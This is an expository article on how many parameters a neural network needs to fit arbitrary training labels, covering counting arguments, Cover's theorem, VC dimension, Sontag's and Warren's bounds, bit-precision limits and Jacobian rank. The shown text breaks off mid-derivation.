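# How many connections a neural network needs to fit its training data, and what extra parameters add

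## What it means for a network to fit its training data

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns one or more numbers as output. To set the adjustable numbers, people usually collect training data, a set of N example inputs, each paired with the desired answer. Each pair is called a training sample, and the answer is its label. They then run a procedure that changes the adjustable numbers until the network's outputs match the labels well.

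As a rule of thumb, a network needs to be about as large as its training data to reproduce every label, whatever the labels are. *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations* (Vershynin, 2020) states that networks "with more connections than the size of the training data" can often memorise the data with 100% accuracy. *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (Baum, 1988) had suggested that a number of weights proportional to the number of samples, N, might be enough, even in a network with far fewer units than samples. Vershynin proved a version of this under some conditions on the data and the network. In the simplest cases, the rule follows from counting parameters against data points, but for networks much also depends on what counts as fitting and which data are allowed.

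### A network as a function of its inputs and weights

A network consists of units, each of which multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, subtracts a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to the result. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the result is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs the result itself if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias 2 computes 2×3 − 1×1 − 2 = 3 on the input (3, 1), so a threshold unit would output 1 and a ReLU would output 3. On the input (1, 1) it computes −1, so both would output 0. A threshold unit discards the size of the result, which makes networks of threshold units harder to analyse.

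The units sit in layers, and in a fully connected network each unit receives the outputs of all units in the previous layer. A layer with weight matrix V and bias vector b turns its input x into φ(Vx − b), where the activation φ acts on each entry. The whole network F is the composition of its layers. Each choice of weights and biases makes F a particular function of x, so an architecture, meaning the sizes of the layers and their activations, defines a family of functions. The architecture can fit a data set if at least one function in this family fits it.

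A connection is one weight between two units. The parameters are all the adjustable numbers, both weights and biases, and p is their count. Vershynin draws a small network with three inputs, two intermediate ("hidden") layers of four and two units, and one output unit. It has 3×4 + 4×2 + 2×1 = 22 connections. The three inputs are plain numbers without biases, but each of the other seven units has one, so p = 22 + 7 = 29. Biases are about a quarter of the parameters in this network, but they hardly affect the count in larger ones. For example, two neighbouring layers of 1,000 units each have a million connections between them and only 2,000 biases. The rule can therefore be stated in connections or parameters almost interchangeably, but not in units.

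### Fitting a labeling exactly

Let the inputs be x₁, …, x_N, each a list of d numbers. A labeling assigns a label y_k to each input x_k, and a network F fits the labeling if some setting of its parameters gives F(x_k) = y_k for every k. Much of the literature uses "memorise" or "interpolate" instead of "fit".

With yes/no labels, such as 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, N inputs have 2^N possible labelings, so twenty pictures have more than a million. Labels can also be real numbers. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, allow any value between −1 and 1 and require the output to match it exactly. For data with many classes, they use one-hot encoding, in which the network has one output per class and must give 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width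 and depth*, number the classes from 1 to C and require a single output to give the correct number. Real-valued labels are the most demanding case for a single output, since a network that can produce any list of values on the N inputs can also produce any list of zeros and ones. The converse does not hold, and some results for yes/no labels have no counterpart for real-valued ones.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) defines a network as able to represent any function of a sample of size n if, for every set of n inputs and every assignment of values to them, some setting of the weights reproduces those values. Because the weights are chosen after the inputs and values, they may be completely different for two labelings that disagree on one picture.

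Requiring a network to fit every labeling makes this a worst-case question, and a particular labeling can be much easier to fit. If a single hyperplane (a flat boundary, like a line in the plane or a plane in space) separates the cats from the dogs, one threshold unit with d + 1 parameters fits any number of pictures. Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, in *Memorization With Neural Nets*, object that results about arbitrary labels fix the architecture before the data, whereas practitioners fit the architecture to data they already have, which probably has some helpful structure. The rule is indeed too pessimistic as advice on how large a network to build. The worst case still has some bearing on practice, because popular image classifiers can fit their training data even when the labels are replaced with random ones.

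### N equations, N unknowns

The expectation that p should be about N comes from school algebra. A line y = a₀ + a₁x has two coefficients, and one can draw a line through any two points with different x. A parabola has three coefficients and passes through any three such points. Take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with labels 1, 3 and 2. Fitting them means solving

a₀ = 1
a₀ + a₁ + a₂ = 3
a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 2

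and the solution is a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3.5, a₂ = −1.5. The numbers on the left that multiply the coefficients depend only on the inputs. The labels appear only on the right, and for these inputs the system has a solution whatever stands there. With a line in place of the parabola there would be three equations for two unknowns, and the labels 1, 3, 5 would still work but 1, 3, 2 would not.

*Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum et al., 2024) uses polynomials to explain why people expect a network to fit about as many samples as it has parameters. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) states the general principle: "Solving n equations generically requires only n unknowns."

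A network's output is not linear in its weights, because the weights of one layer multiply numbers that depend on the weights of earlier layers. The number of weights is therefore only a good guess at how many examples the network can fit, and it can be too high or too low. If one layer of a large network consists of a single threshold unit, every later layer receives either a 0 or a 1, and a million connections placed after it add nothing. Sontag, in *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets*, mentions a unit with a sine activation and one weight γ, which outputs yes when sin(γx) is positive. For almost any list of real inputs, however long, and any yes/no labeling of them, some γ produces that labeling, because a fast enough wave can be positive or negative at each point as required. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) describes a similar trick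 for real-valued labels, in which a fixed number of units with a saw-like activation fits generic data to any given accuracy. It calls such constructions fragile, and shows that the number of examples a network can fit again has a ceiling close to the number of parameters if the weights are limited in size and the outputs must be right by some margin. The counting rule therefore requires ordinary units, such as threshold or ReLU units, and even for those the precision of the weights matters.

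### Generic data and general position

Bubeck and Sellke use the word "generically" to exclude certain unlucky inputs. The simplest case is two equal inputs with different labels. In the parabola example, these would give two equations with the same left side and different right sides. No function can satisfy both, so adding parameters doesn't help.

Other arrangements make the data harder to fit, but not impossible. If three points are placed at random on a plane, the chance that the third lies exactly on the line through the first two is zero. Points in the plane are in general position if no three of them lie on one line. For inputs with d coordinates, *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020) uses the corresponding condition that no hyperplane contains more than d of the points. Data are generic if they avoid a set of exceptional arrangements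 like these that has probability zero whenever the inputs come from a continuous distribution.

A short calculation shows what goes wrong when many inputs share a line. Every input then has the form a + tv, where a is a fixed point, v a direction, and t the position along the line. A unit with weights w and bias b computes

w·(a + tv) − b = (w·v)t − (b − w·a).

When inputs with d coordinates all lie on a line a + tv, a first-layer unit with weights w and threshold b has d + 1 parameters, but only the two combinations w·v and b − w·a affect its output. The network behaves as if its inputs had one coordinate, and most of its first-layer connections are redundant. Each threshold unit in the first layer switches at only one place along the line, and labels that alternate between yes and no along N points require N − 1 switches. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs 999 hidden units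 to fit alternating labels on 1,000 such inputs with 100 coordinates each. If the inputs are in general position, Baum's construction needs only N/d hidden units, which is 10. Those 10 units have 1,000 connections to the inputs, consistent with the rule of one per sample, while the 999 units have almost a hundred times as many.

Real data need not be generic in this sense. If one corner pixel is black in every picture of a collection, all the pictures lie in the hyperplane where that coordinate is zero. One can drop the pixel, but subtler regularities are harder to remove, and theorems replace genericity with different assumptions. Yun and colleagues assume only distinct inputs for their main results on ReLU networks. Vershynin shows that this is not enough for threshold networks, because two inputs on the same side of every first-layer threshold produce identical outputs from that layer,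 and no later layer can tell them apart. His theorem therefore assumes separated data, meaning inputs of length 1 with a minimum distance between any two.

Some architectures cannot fit every set of labels, however many parameters they have. *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Geuchen, 2026) studies networks whose output stays the same when the image shifts horizontally or vertically. Such a network cannot give an image and its shifted copy different labels.

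### Some set of inputs, almost every set, or every set

A network shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every yes/no labeling of that set. The claim that a network "can shatter N inputs" is ambiguous, because it can mean that the network shatters at least one set of N inputs, almost every such set, or every such set.

Sontag works out the difference between shattering some, almost every and every set of a given size for straight lines in the plane, where a point (x, y) is labeled yes if ax + by + c is positive, so there are three coefficients. Lines can shatter any three points that are not on one line, because in each of the eight labelings either all the points agree or one differs from the other two, and a line can separate that one. They cannot shatter three points on a line, because no line separates the middle point from both of its neighbours. They cannot shatter any set of four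 points either. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. The largest size is therefore three for shattering some set, three for almost every set, and two for every set of distinct points.

A network's VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of inputs it can shatter. The network needs to shatter only one set of that size. Its capacity, in roughly Vershynin's sense, is the largest N for which it can fit generic sets of N inputs under every labeling. Yun and colleagues use the similar term "memorization capacity" for the strictest version, in which the network must be able to fit every set of N distinct inputs with any real-valued labels. They remark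 that this differs from the VC dimension only in requiring every set of N inputs rather than at least one.

Capacity cannot exceed the VC dimension, so an upper limit on the VC dimension also limits capacity. But a large VC dimension does not establish a large capacity, since it may come from a single carefully arranged set. For this reason, Yang and Yang call the limit from the VC dimension relatively weak and point to a stronger result. In *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters*, Sontag (1997) proved that for certain classes of analytic functions with p parameters, there are whole regions of arrangements of 2p + 2 inputs that the class cannot shatter. The class still fails if every point in such an arrangement moves slightly, so these arrangements cannot be dismissed as having probability zero.

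A single threshold unit can produce the same number of labelings on any set of N points in general position. Vershynin quotes a 1989 observation by Mitchison and Durbin that this is not true of multilayer networks, which can fit more labelings of one such set than of another.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

All of these definitions require that suitable weights exist, but not that anyone can find them. In practice, training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training samples. Gradient descent can stop at weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. With threshold units it cannot start, because a small change in a weight normally leaves the output unchanged.

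Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measure how many samples a network can fit in practice. They train it on a small number of samples and, if it fits them all, start again from scratch with more, until it fails. Before accepting a failure, they check that training has reached a minimum of the error, and they repeat the run from other random starting points. They find that standard training methods often fit far fewer samples than the network has parameters. The result depends on the network, the data and the training method. A failed run therefore does not show that no weights fit the data, though a successful run does show that such weights exist for the labels it fit.

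Some specially designed networks have been proven to train successfully near the size the rule suggests. *Mildly Overparametrized Neural Nets can Memorize Training Data Efficiently* (2019) considers a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of 2d + 2 units with quadratic activation. The paper proves that gradient descent with small random disturbances can fit this network to any labels for up to d(d + 1)/2 samples in general position. At that maximum, the network has four input connections per sample.

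## Why a network with too few connections cannot fit arbitrary labels

Proving that a network is too small requires ruling out every setting of its weights. The standard proofs fix the N inputs, let the weights vary, and compare the set of output lists the network can produce with the set of labelings it has to produce. They compare the two sets by dimension for real-valued labels and by number of elements for yes/no labels, where both sets are finite.

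### Real-valued labels and the volume-zero argument

In *Size of Multilayer Networks for Exact Learning*, Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy hold the training inputs fixed and treat the network as a function of its weights. Each setting of the p weights gives N outputs, one per sample, so the network defines a map from p-dimensional space into N-dimensional space. The network can fit every labeling only if this map reaches every point of the N-dimensional space.

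A straight line evaluated at the inputs 0, 1 and 2 gives three outputs, and the first minus twice the second plus the third is always zero. The possible output triples therefore form a plane in three-dimensional space, and three labels drawn at random from a continuous distribution lie on that plane with probability zero.

The reachable set of a neural network is curved, but it still has no volume if the number of parameters p is less than the number of samples N. Suppose the map from parameters to outputs is Lipschitz, meaning that moving the parameters by a small distance r moves the outputs by at most K times r, for some constant K. Divide a unit cube of parameter space into ε^(−p) small cubes with side ε. The map sends each small cube into a region whose volume is at most a constant times ε^N, so the total volume is at most a constant times ε^(N−p), which shrinks to zero as ε does. For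 example, with two parameters, three samples and a side of 1/1000, there are a million small squares. Ignoring the constant, each has an image with a volume of at most a billionth, so the total is at most a thousandth. Countably many unit cubes fill the whole parameter space, so the full reachable set also has volume zero, and the network cannot fit almost all labelings exactly.

Yang and Yang give a version of this argument for ReLU networks. The outputs are continuous and piecewise polynomial in the weights, so the Lipschitz condition holds on every bounded region, though K differs between regions. They conclude that N cannot exceed p if the network must fit labels that can take any value in some interval. This holds for any N distinct inputs, however far apart they are.

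The Lipschitz condition matters because a curve that is only continuous can pass through every point of a square, as Peano showed in 1890. A set of volume zero can also come arbitrarily close to every point of a box. The reachable set of the fixed-size network with a saw-like activation does this, so the network can fit generic data to any given accuracy. The reachable set of a ReLU network cannot, because it consists of finitely many polynomial pieces. If p is less than N, almost every labeling lies at some positive distance from all of these pieces.

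The limit is slightly lower for ReLU networks. Doubling a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so one parameter per hidden unit is redundant. N is therefore at most p minus the number of hidden units, which equals the number of connections plus one if the network has a single linear output. The small network with 22 connections and 29 parameters has six hidden units, so if they are ReLUs it can fit arbitrary real labels on at most 23 samples.

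Networks with hidden threshold units do much worse on real-valued labels. On a fixed set of inputs, the hidden units can produce only finitely many patterns of zeros and ones, so only the weights of the linear output unit can adjust the output continuously. If the last hidden layer has H units, the outputs the network can produce on those inputs lie in finitely many linear subspaces of dimension at most H + 1. Fitting N arbitrary real labels therefore takes at least N − 1 units in that layer, however many connections come before it. For threshold networks, the rule of one connection per sample can only hold for discrete labels.

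If each of the N labels is a list of m numbers, the network must satisfy Nm equations. Elisseeff and Paugam-Moisy consider networks with d inputs, one hidden layer, m outputs and no biases. Such a network has d + m weights per hidden unit, so it needs at least Nm/(d + m) hidden units. For 1,000 samples with 90 inputs and 10 outputs, the minimum is 100 hidden units, which have 10,000 weights in total.

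### Cover's count for a single threshold unit

The dimension argument doesn't apply directly to yes/no labels, because only the sign of the output matters and a few weights can therefore produce many labelings. Thomas Cover's 1965 function counting theorem gives the exact number of labelings for one threshold unit with d weights and no bias. The unit outputs yes on input x if w·x is positive.

In the proof, each input x_k divides the space of all weight vectors w into two halves along the hyperplane w·x_k = 0. The unit outputs yes on x_k in one half and no in the other. N inputs give N hyperplanes through the origin, which cut the space into regions. All weight vectors in one region produce the same labeling, and different regions produce different labelings, so the number of labelings equals the number of regions.

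Let C(N, d) be the number of regions when the inputs are in general position, which here means that any d of them are linearly independent. A new input adds a hyperplane, which splits some of the existing regions in two and misses the others. The number it splits equals the number of pieces into which the old hyperplanes cut the new one. Since the new hyperplane has d − 1 dimensions, there are C(N, d − 1) such pieces. Therefore

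C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1).

A single input gives two regions, and so does any number of inputs if d = 1. The recursion follows the same addition rule as Pascal's triangle, and its solution is

C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1.

For d = 2 the formula gives 2N, the number of sectors formed when N lines through a point cut the plane. Cover and Efron trace the geometric theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number of dimensions.

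A bias counts as one more weight, attached to an extra input that always equals 1. A line in the plane then has three weights, so the formula gives C(4, 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings of four points. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the two missing labelings are those in which opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners have different labels.

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the share of all labelings that the unit can realise. This share equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d − 1 heads. For a unit with ten weights:

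| Samples (N) | Labelings realised | All labelings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 15 | 29,826 | 32,768 | 91% |
| 20 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | 50% |
| 30 | 32,979,092 | 1,073,741,824 | 3.1% |

At N = 20 there are 19 tosses, and at most nine heads is exactly as likely as at least ten, so the share is exactly one half. The same symmetry holds at N = 2d for every d. For large N, the notes *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* replace the coin tosses with a bell curve. In the notation used here, the share is approximately

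½ · [1 + erf(d√(2/N) − √(N/2))],

where erf is the error function, which rises from −1 to 1. For ten weights and 30 samples this gives 3.4%, close to the exact value.

The drop becomes steeper, relative to d, as d grows. A unit with 1,000 weights can fit all but about one in a million labelings of 1,800 inputs. With 2,200 inputs, it can fit only about one labeling in 100,000. People therefore say that a threshold unit has a capacity of two samples per weight, a figure that Koford and Brown had already found in experiments. This capacity applies to typical labelings, such as ones drawn by coin tosses. A unit that must fit every labeling can handle only d samples in general position, or one per weight.

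The physicist Elizabeth Gardner derived the same factor of two in 1988 with methods from statistical mechanics. She calculated what share of all weight vectors of a given length fits random labels on random inputs, rather than counting labelings. As the number of samples per weight approaches two, this share typically shrinks to zero. The method also covers units that must classify each sample correctly by a margin. If the margin equals the typical size of the unit's weighted sum, the capacity falls from two to about 0.5 samples per weight. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses an extension of this capacity from single points to clouds of points, such as a network's internal responses to many pictures of cats.

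### From one unit to a network

Cover's formula also gives an upper limit when the inputs are not in general position, because coincidences between hyperplanes can only reduce the number of regions. A threshold unit with m parameters, including its bias, can therefore produce at most C(N, m) labelings of any N inputs, and C(N, m) ≤ N^m when N ≥ 2.

In a network of threshold units, each first-layer unit has d + 1 parameters and so at most N^(d+1) ways to respond to the N inputs. Once the first layer's responses are fixed, the second layer receives N fixed lists of zeros and ones, and the same limit applies to each of its units. Multiplying the limits for all units adds up the exponents, so a network with p parameters can realise at most N^p labelings. To fit all 2^N of them it needs N^p ≥ 2^N, or

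p ≥ N / log₂N.

*An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks* (Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues, 2021) credits Baum with this use of Cover's theorem. Baum showed that any such network needs on the order of N/log N connections to fit N points in general position, however far apart they are. For a million samples, the inequality requires about 50,000 parameters. Baum's construction uses about one connection per sample, so the two results differ by a factor of log₂N, or about 20 here.

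As with real-valued labels, a network with fewer parameters than this bound can fit almost none of the possible labelings. A threshold network with 40,000 parameters, for example, can fit at most about 2^797,000 of the 2^1,000,000 labelings of a million inputs, so the chance that it can fit a labeling drawn at random is less than one in 2^200,000.

The same count limits the VC dimension, because it holds for every set of inputs, including the one easiest to shatter. Solving N ≤ p·log₂N for N gives a limit of order p log p. A threshold network with 1,000 parameters, for example, cannot shatter any set of more than about 13,700 inputs. A limit on the VC dimension of all threshold networks must include the logarithm, because some of these networks shatter sets whose size is of order p log p.

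### Warren's bound and ReLU networks

The layer-by-layer count breaks down for ReLU networks. A ReLU passes on the size of its weighted sum, so the first layer can send infinitely many different lists of numbers to the second. However, the number of sign patterns is still finite, and a theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 limits it. In the form that Yang and Yang use, M polynomials of degree at most D in p variables, with p no larger than M, can show at most

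2 · (2eMD/p)^p

different combinations of signs, where e is about 2.718. For one variable the reason is simple. Each polynomial has at most D roots, so M of them have at most MD roots in total, and these cut the line into at most MD + 1 intervals. No polynomial changes sign within an interval. With p variables the number of regions can grow like the p-th power of MD. Adding samples increases M, which sits in the base, while the number of weights sits in the exponent.

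To apply the theorem, we treat the weights as the variables. For fixed inputs, the weighted sums in the first layer are linear in the weights, and their signs determine which ReLUs are active on which inputs. In a region of weight space where this pattern stays the same, the sums in the second layer are polynomials of degree 2. Their signs divide the region further, and the same happens at each later hidden layer. With L hidden layers, the output is a polynomial of degree at most L + 1 in each final region, and its sign is the label.

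Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues multiply Warren's limits for the successive layers. Each layer's sums depend on all the weights before it, so the exponent for a layer includes every parameter up to and including that layer, and first-layer weights are counted again at every later layer. The total exponent can therefore reach about L·p, whereas for threshold networks it is only p. This gives a VC dimension of at most order L·p·log p. They also prove that this limit is nearly tight.

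A network of narrow layers can have a depth almost proportional to its number of parameters, p, so its VC dimension may be close to p². Koiran and Sontag had already constructed networks with continuous activations whose VC dimension grows like the square of the number of weights. A limit of p² implies only that fitting N samples takes at least about √N parameters, or 1,000 for a million samples. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) shows that close to √N parameters are enough for separated data, so a better proof could not raise the minimum much for such data.

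### Sontag's theorem

A deep network's large VC dimension can depend on conveniently arranged inputs. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2023) describes a ReLU network, due to Matus Telgarsky, that outputs 0 on even numbers and 1 on odd numbers from 0 to 2^m − 1. It has a small fixed width and a depth proportional to m, so with some tens of layers its output can switch between 0 and 1 a million times. But the switches are evenly spaced, and a few hundred weights cannot move a million switches independently, as fitting alternating labels on irregularly spaced inputs would require.

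Sontag's theorem, by which a network with p parameters fails on whole regions of arrangements of 2p + 2 inputs, makes this precise. A network that shatters every set of k inputs in general position must therefore have k ≤ 2p + 1, or equivalently

p ≥ (k − 1)/2.

The number 2p + 2 comes from placing two inputs very close together at each of p + 1 locations and labeling one yes and the other no. To fit these labels, the network must change its answer between the two inputs in each pair, so the boundary between yes and no must pass through all p + 1 locations, up to a tiny error. Each location imposes one equation on the weights, and for almost every choice of locations, the resulting p + 1 equations in p unknowns have no solution. If the boundary misses by some positive distance, it still misses after the inputs move slightly, so the placements where the network fails fill a whole region.

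For example, a straight line in the plane has two degrees of freedom, its direction and position. It can separate the two points in each of any two close pairs, but it cannot do so for three pairs unless they happen to line up. The dimension argument for real-valued labels therefore also applies to yes/no labels when the points come in close pairs.

For claims about generic data, this result is stronger than a VC bound. One region of failures is enough to refute the claim that a network fits generic data, whereas bounding the VC dimension requires showing that every set of a given size fails, including the regular grids on which deep networks do well. Sontag's earlier *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* introduced a matching measure, the largest size at which every set of inputs has sets arbitrarily close to it that the network can shatter. For a ReLU network with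 1,000 parameters, Sontag's theorem caps this measure at 2,001, while the VC dimension could be in the hundreds of thousands if the network is deep enough. The theorem also removes the logarithm from Baum's bound, so fitting generic data takes at least about half a parameter per sample.

The theorem does not cover every activation, and the sine unit with one weight is an exception. Sontag also proved a slightly weaker version of it for piecewise-analytic functions. Siegel notes that the bound of (N − 1)/2 parameters holds for networks with piecewise polynomial activations, which include ReLUs.

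Sontag's theorem also does not give the size of the regions of failure. If they contain only sets with almost coinciding inputs, they may be irrelevant to real data. Siegel therefore asks how close the inputs have to be. The proof takes T evenly spaced points on a line and groups neighbours into T/2 pairs. Any N/2 of these pairs, labeled yes and no within each pair, form a data set that the network must fit. A single function with at most M sign changes can serve only those data sets whose pairs all sit at its sign changes. Fitting every data set therefore takes at least

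(T/4M)^(N/2)

different sign patterns on the T points. Warren's theorem limits the number of patterns to the p-th power of T times a factor that depends on the network but not on T. If T is large enough, the powers of T decide the comparison, and p must be at least a fixed fraction of N. For ReLU networks, Siegel proves that p ≥ N/6 is necessary if the network must fit all sets of N inputs with a minimum distance below e^(−cN), where c is a constant.

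Real images are much farther apart than that. If colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per colour, are scaled into a ball of radius 1, any two different ones are at least about 1/14,000 apart. This is far more than e^(−cN) for a training set of thousands. The linear lower bound for yes/no labels applies when inputs can be arbitrarily close, so it does not by itself require a linear number of parameters for a photo collection. Yang and Yang cover part of the range between these cases. For networks with equally wide layers, inputs at least δ apart and C classes, they prove that the number of parameters must be at least of the order of the smaller of N and log(1/δ) + √(N log C).

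### Counting bits

All the bounds so far treat weights as real numbers with unlimited precision. A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, b, often 16 or 32. The p parameters then have at most 2^(pb) settings, so the architecture can represent at most 2^(pb) different functions. With C classes there are C^N labelings of N fixed inputs, and no function fits two of them. Fitting all of them therefore requires

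p·b ≥ N·log₂C.

Specifying an arbitrary labeling of 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. To be able to fit every such labeling, a network needs at least about 5,200 parameters of 32 bits, 10,400 of 16 bits, or 166,000 of a single bit each. A network whose parameters hold 20 bits fewer than this can fit at most about one labeling in a million, so it is very unlikely to fit random labels. The argument doesn't depend on layers, activations or the arrangement of the inputs, so it also applies to a decision tree or a lookup table.

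Rajput and colleagues prove a slightly more general bound for yes/no labels, where the model must also work for inputs not fixed in advance. Let P be the largest number of possible inputs that are all more than δ apart. For any two of these inputs, some version of the model must give different answers, so no two can have the same list of answers across all versions. K versions allow only 2^K different lists, so K must be at least log₂P, and specifying one version takes at least log₂log₂P bits. The full requirement is the larger of N and log₂log₂P bits.

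The second term is tiny in practice, because the double logarithm means that even an enormous number of possible inputs adds only a few dozen bits. Rajput and colleagues also prove that some learning algorithm needs only a constant multiple of the number of bits in the bound. For models in general, the bound therefore can't be improved by more than a constant factor, though a particular kind of network may need more bits.

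Allowing a few mistakes lowers the requirement only moderately. Suppose a network has to get just 90% of the yes/no labels right. Each function it can compute is then accurate enough for every labeling that differs from the function's outputs on at most a tenth of the N samples. There are at most about 2^(0.47N) such labelings, so covering all 2^N takes at least about 2^(0.53N) functions, or 0.53 bits per sample instead of 1. If only 50% of the labels have to be right, the requirement almost disappears, because for any labeling either "always yes" or "always no" is right on at least half the samples.

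The bit count also explains how the sine unit can label N inputs in any way with a single weight. That weight must have at least 2^N distinguishable values, so it needs at least N bits. A network that fits any N yes/no labels with √N parameters must store at least √N bits per parameter on average. Such precision doesn't help threshold networks. They can produce at most N^p labelings with p parameters, or 2^(p·log₂N), so each parameter contributes at most log₂N bits, about 20 for a million samples, however many digits it has.

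## Why about as many connections as samples are enough for generic data

The lower limits on p rule out smaller networks, but they don't guarantee that a network with p ≥ N can fit the data. Having as many unknowns as equations doesn't guarantee it either, because it is easy to build large networks in which most of the weights are redundant.

### Networks in which extra parameters add nothing

A network with 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units each, one output and no biases has 10×100 + 100×100 + 100 = 11,100 weights. If every unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged, the output is a linear function of the 10 inputs, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The 11,100 weights then determine only 10 coefficients, so the network can fit arbitrary labels on at most 10 samples.

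A curved activation is not always enough. Suppose a network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its weighted sum of the inputs. The network's output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and 10 inputs have only 55 such products, counting squares. The network therefore cannot fit arbitrary labels on 56 samples, even with a million hidden units.

The two cases described earlier, a layer with a single threshold unit and inputs on one line, also waste parameters. Vershynin's theorem for threshold networks therefore doesn't count the connections from the inputs to the first hidden layer or from the first hidden layer to the second. It also requires every hidden layer to have at least a constant multiple of (log N)⁵ units.

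### The Jacobian and its rank

One can check whether a network's parameters affect its outputs independently by examining its Jacobian J, a matrix with one row per sample and one column per parameter. The entry in row k and column j is the derivative of the output on sample k with respect to parameter j, or how fast that output changes as the parameter changes. If the parameters change by a small vector Δ, the outputs change by approximately JΔ.

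The rank of J is its number of linearly independent rows. If the rank is N, then every list of N small output changes equals JΔ for some Δ. A rank of N requires at least N columns, so p must be at least N. But for the linear network above, J has 11,100 columns and a rank of at most 10, whatever the weights and the number of samples.

JΔ only approximates the change in outputs, but the inverse function theorem gives an exact result when J has rank N. In that case, J has N independent columns. If we vary only the N parameters that correspond to these columns, we have N unknowns and N outputs, and the theorem guarantees that some nearby parameters produce exactly any list of outputs within some positive distance of the current one. So if the Jacobian has rank N at a single setting of the parameters, the network can fit every labeling close enough to its current outputs.

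For ReLU networks the rank cannot reach p, because each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights can be rescaled without changing the function. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) analyzes a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. The network has 10 weights, but a related Jacobian, for the products of weights along each path through the network, has rank 10 − 4 = 6 for almost all weights.

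Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that such rescaling is usually the only reason the rank is lower than the number of parameters. If the input and all hidden layers have at least two units, the largest rank over all weights and inputs is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. For the earlier network with 29 parameters and six hidden units, this gives 23, which equals the upper limit on the number of samples. So for some set of 23 inputs and some setting of the weights, small changes to the weights can produce any labels close to the network's current outputs. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) tested nine architectures numerically, including convolutional and residual networks for images, and also found no other reduction in rank. In each ReLU network, the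 measured rank equalled the number of parameters minus the number of independent rescalings.

### A network with two hidden units

A small network illustrates what full rank achieves and its limits. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, no biases, and two hidden units that cube their weighted sums. The first unit starts with weights (1, 0), the second with (0, 1), and both with an output weight of 1, so the network initially computes x₁³ + x₂³.

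The derivative of t³ is 3t², so the units have slopes 3x₁² and 3x₂². The derivative of the output with respect to an input weight is the product of the unit's output weight, its slope, and the input that the weight multiplies. For four inputs this gives the following Jacobian, with the network's current output in the second column.

| Input | Output | Unit 1, weight on x₁ | Unit 1, weight on x₂ | Unit 2, weight on x₁ | Unit 2, weight on x₂ |
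|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

The four rows are independent, so the rank is 4. Suppose we want to raise the output on (1, 1) without changing the other three outputs. The rows for (1, 0) and (0, 1) require the two outer weights to stay at 1, and the row for (1, −1) requires the two inner weights to change by equal amounts. Raising both inner weights from 0 to 0.01 should raise the output on (1, 1) by 0.06.

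The actual outputs are 1.000001, 1.000001, 2.060602 and 0. The tiny errors in the first two come from the curvature of the cube function. Lowering the outer weights from 1 to about 0.9999997 makes the first two outputs exactly 1, while the third becomes about 2.0606 and the fourth stays exactly 0.

The same network cannot fit the labels 0, 0, 1, 0. Unless its output is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a single line through the origin, where the two cubes cancel. The labels require a 1 at (1, 1) and zeros at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which lie on three different lines through the origin. Changing the labels slightly doesn't help. The four labels determine the cubic the network would have to compute, here x₁x₂(x₁ + x₂)/2. This cubic is zero on three lines, and a small change in the labels only moves those lines a little. A network can therefore have a Jacobian of full rank and still be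 unable to fit any labeling in a whole region.

### From nearby labelings to all labelings

Subtracting the original network from the adjusted copy solves this problem. The outputs on the four inputs become 0, 0, 0.0606 and 0, and dividing by 0.0606 gives exactly 0, 0, 1 and 0. The result is a single network with four hidden units, two with output weights of about 16.5 and two with output weights of about −16.5.

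This works for any labeling y. Let F(θ₀) be the list of outputs at a setting θ₀ where the Jacobian has rank N. For a small enough ε, the list F(θ₀) + εy is close to F(θ₀), so some nearby setting θ produces it exactly. Rearranging gives
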